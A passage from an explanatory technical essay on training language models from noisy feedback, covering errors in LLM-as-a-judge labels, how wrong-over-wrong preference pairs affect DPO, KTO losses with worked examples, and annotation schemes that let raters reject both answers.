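Suppose 60% of the new answers are right, but the judge now accepts 40% of wrong answers instead of 20%. It will accept 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70% of all the answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives 71%, so the developer sees an 11-point improvement that never happened. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one checked sample for several models can make the worse model appear better. Checking a fresh sample from each model, and again after each round of training, avoids these errors. At the labelling costs that Liu and colleagues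 report, 200 checks would cost $20 to $140, though checking difficult mathematics would cost more.

The method also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, but sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable, as when people rate whether a comment is toxic. Evaluators usually make each person pick one verdict and treat the combined verdict as the truth. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with five commercial models. The judge that looked best against the combined verdict performed 34% worse than the one chosen when the researchers allowed for several reasonable verdicts.

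### What the estimate can't repair

Even with a perfect estimate, the developer can't tell which labels are wrong. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the example judge accepts 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and rejects 60 right answers and 320 wrong ones. The developer learns only that about 13% of the accepted answers are wrong.

If the developer pairs accepted answers with rejected answers to the same questions, and the questions are equally hard, the pairs break down as follows.

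| Kind of pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 73% |
| Right over right | 14% |
| Wrong over wrong | 11% |
| Wrong over right | 2% |

Checking a sample of pairs can still provide the noise rate for robust DPO or UDPO. However, both methods assume that the errors are random, and a single average rate doesn't show whether they are.

Reading the mistakes may help more. If 15 of the 20 wrong answers the judge accepted sound confident, but only 30 of the 80 it rejected do, the judge probably favours a confident tone. The developer can then have people check the confident answers, or remove pairs in which only the chosen answer is confident.

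### Marks on single answers

All these measures still produce pairs, and a pair can't show that both of its answers are false. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single answers marked good or bad, so two false answers can both be marked bad.

For an answer y to prompt x, let r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which measures how much training has raised the answer's log-probability. In the form given by *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the losses are

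- for a good answer, λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- for a bad answer, λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

Here z₀ is a reference point based on an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from where it started. λ_D and λ_U weight the good and bad answers, and β and σ play the same roles as in DPO. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and both weights at 1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. If training lowers an answer's log-probability by 20, its loss falls to 0.12 if marked bad but rises to 0.88 if marked good.

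The model in the earlier example gives the right answer, A, with probability 0.2, and two wrong answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. If B is labelled as preferred to C, one DPO step of size 1 lowers the probability of A to 0.17. If B and C are both marked bad, pushing down on both with a step of the same size raises the probability of A to 0.30.

The benefit is less certain in a real model, which can give many other wrong answers. Marking an answer as bad makes it less likely but doesn't identify the right one, so the model may shift to another common mistake.

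KTO also limits the influence of any single mark, because its loss can't exceed λ_D or λ_U, but it doesn't correct wrong marks. With the example judge, 13% of the answers marked good would be wrong and 16% of those marked bad would be right.

KTO protects against false chosen answers only if the marks record whether each answer is acceptable. The experiments in *KTO* instead used ordinary preference pairs and marked every chosen answer good and every rejected answer bad, which the paper calls naive. If both answers in a pair are false, the less wrong one is still marked good, and training makes it more likely, as DPO would be expected to. The paper's finding that KTO does at least as well as DPO therefore doesn't show that KTO handles false chosen answers better.

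### Letting annotators reject both answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human labels, keeps the "Neither response is valid" option from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The 2025 guidelines reserve this option for egregious faults, and under the 2024 guidelines, annotators should prefer a misleading answer to a wrong one. Some pairs of wrong answers will therefore still get an ordinary preference label.

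*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to evaluate trained models. Annotators see the correct answer and choose between "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". They judge correctness first and consider length or fluency only when the answers are otherwise equal. For training, it would be better to split the last option in two. If both answers are wrong, a developer can mark both as bad for KTO, but if the annotator can't judge them, the developer should leave both unmarked.

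The simplest use of such labels is to discard pairs in which both answers are wrong, but this can remove much of the data. If a model answers a hard question correctly 20% of the time, both of its answers are wrong in 64% of pairs. Discarding those pairs would also give up the improvement that Yao and colleagues found from training on wrong-over-wrong pairs.

The evidence on how much harm such pairs do is mixed. He and colleagues got much better results from high-scoring pairs and suggest that low-scoring ones may amplify the noise in poor answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found much smaller differences between training on 2,000 pairs of good answers and training on 2,000 pairs of bad ones. Mistral-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 4.2 with the good pairs and 3.3 with the bad ones, while Llama 3 8B's was 2.7 and 2.9. But the two answers in each pair had identical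 scores, so neither set contained much information about which answer was better.

These experiments compare different pairs, not different labels for the same pairs. A more direct test would train on one set of wrong-over-wrong pairs in three ways: DPO with the less wrong answer preferred, KTO with that answer marked good, and KTO with both answers marked bad. If models learn from the sounder steps in the less wrong answer, marking both answers bad could remove that benefit.
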